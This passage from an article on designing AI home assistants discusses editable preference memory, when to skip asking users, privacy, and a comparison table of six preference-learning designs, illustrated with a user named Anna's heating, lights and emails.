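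How much a service learns this way depends on how many people write such a line and how many later revise it. Many of the Nest owners hadn't looked at their schedules for more than six months, which is a discouraging precedent. General statements can also be wrong, as when people ranked urgency first but then chose help with the emails that took the most effort.

Unlike a settings page, an editable memory lets people see what the assistant has inferred and correct it before it causes a mistake. The memory should distinguish what Anna said from what the assistant guessed. Otherwise "prefers 17 degrees", inferred because she said nothing all winter, would look like something she had told it, and she might leave it uncorrected for the same reason she left the heating alone.

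### When to leave automation alone

Many automatic actions don't need these designs. Suppose Anna's assistant turns off the kitchen light every night and is right 95% of the time. She needs five seconds to fix a mistake and three to answer a question. Over a 30-night month, she would spend about eight seconds fixing mistakes, compared with 90 answering nightly questions. Even if her habits changed and the assistant were wrong every night, asking her once a month would correct the problem and take less of her time than asking every night.

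People value having less to think about. One ThermoCoach participant said, "I loved it because somebody was thinking for me." A participant in the writing study liked unprompted suggestions because, with a chatbot, "I don't even know what question to ask." An assistant that kept asking users to explain themselves would remove part of that benefit.

Collecting fewer preferences also protects privacy. Wu and colleagues warn that a system built to gather them could ask intrusive questions or keep the answers longer than people expect. They recommend letting people update and delete what it stores. A household may reasonably accept slightly less accurate lighting in exchange for one less record of when everyone goes to bed.

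An assistant may not know when the stakes are low. Letting an empty house warm up by eight degrees is harmless in most homes, but it could harm a pet left inside, and 25 of the 36 households in the ThermoCoach trial had pets. Yang and colleagues suggest asking about pets and sleep preferences when generating a schedule. Asking one such question at the start could make it safe to leave the automation alone for months.

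### Combining the designs

The table compares the six designs.

| Design | Signal it restores | Cost to the user | Remaining bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest and let the person choose | A choice between options | Reading and comparing | Only the options on offer; unread suggestions look like refusals | Three-group field trial, measuring energy |
| Ask before acting | Facts missing from the record | Interruptions, many unnecessary | People who tire of answering | Several tests, all with simulated users |
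| Draft, then approve or edit | What was wrong and what should replace it | Reading each draft | Unread approvals; the draft's own influence | One-week writing study; Anthropic's test of approvals |
| Hold-outs | Requests made without the assistant | Occasional loss of help | People who don't ask; preferences the assistant has already changed | Established statistics, but no published trial on an always-on assistant |
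| Undo with a reason | Whether a correction is temporary | One tap or a short answer | Mistakes nobody notices | Interviews |
| Written preferences | Aims, exceptions and untried wishes | Writing and reviewing | Outdated or overly general statements | One-week writing study with paid participants |

No single design covers everything, but they fit together fairly well. The stakes and how easily the person can reverse an action should determine whether the assistant acts at all:

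- If a mistake is costly and hard to undo, such as sending an angry email, the assistant should ask for any missing facts, prepare a draft and wait for approval.
- If a mistake is costly but reversible, such as a heating schedule that wastes energy, it should suggest a few options and follow up after some weeks.
- If a mistake is cheap and reversible, it should act and offer an undo button that distinguishes "just this once" from "from now on".
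- If a mistake is cheap but permanent, such as deleting a newsletter, it should make the action reversible, for example by keeping the newsletter in a folder for a month.

An assistant should check more often on preferences that change faster. If there is a 5% chance each month that a preference has changed, the chance that it still holds falls to about 80% after four months. At 1% a month, this takes almost two years. A provider that wanted to stay above 80% would have the assistant ask again, or hold off acting once, at about those intervals. Following the value-of-information rule, the assistant should check sooner where mistakes do more harm or the person rarely corrects it.

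For Anna, this means the assistant sets the bedroom temperature, gives her the two undo buttons, and occasionally leaves the setting to her for an evening. At the start of each winter, it asks whether 17 degrees still suits her. It waits for her approval before inviting anyone to dinner but turns off the kitchen light without asking.
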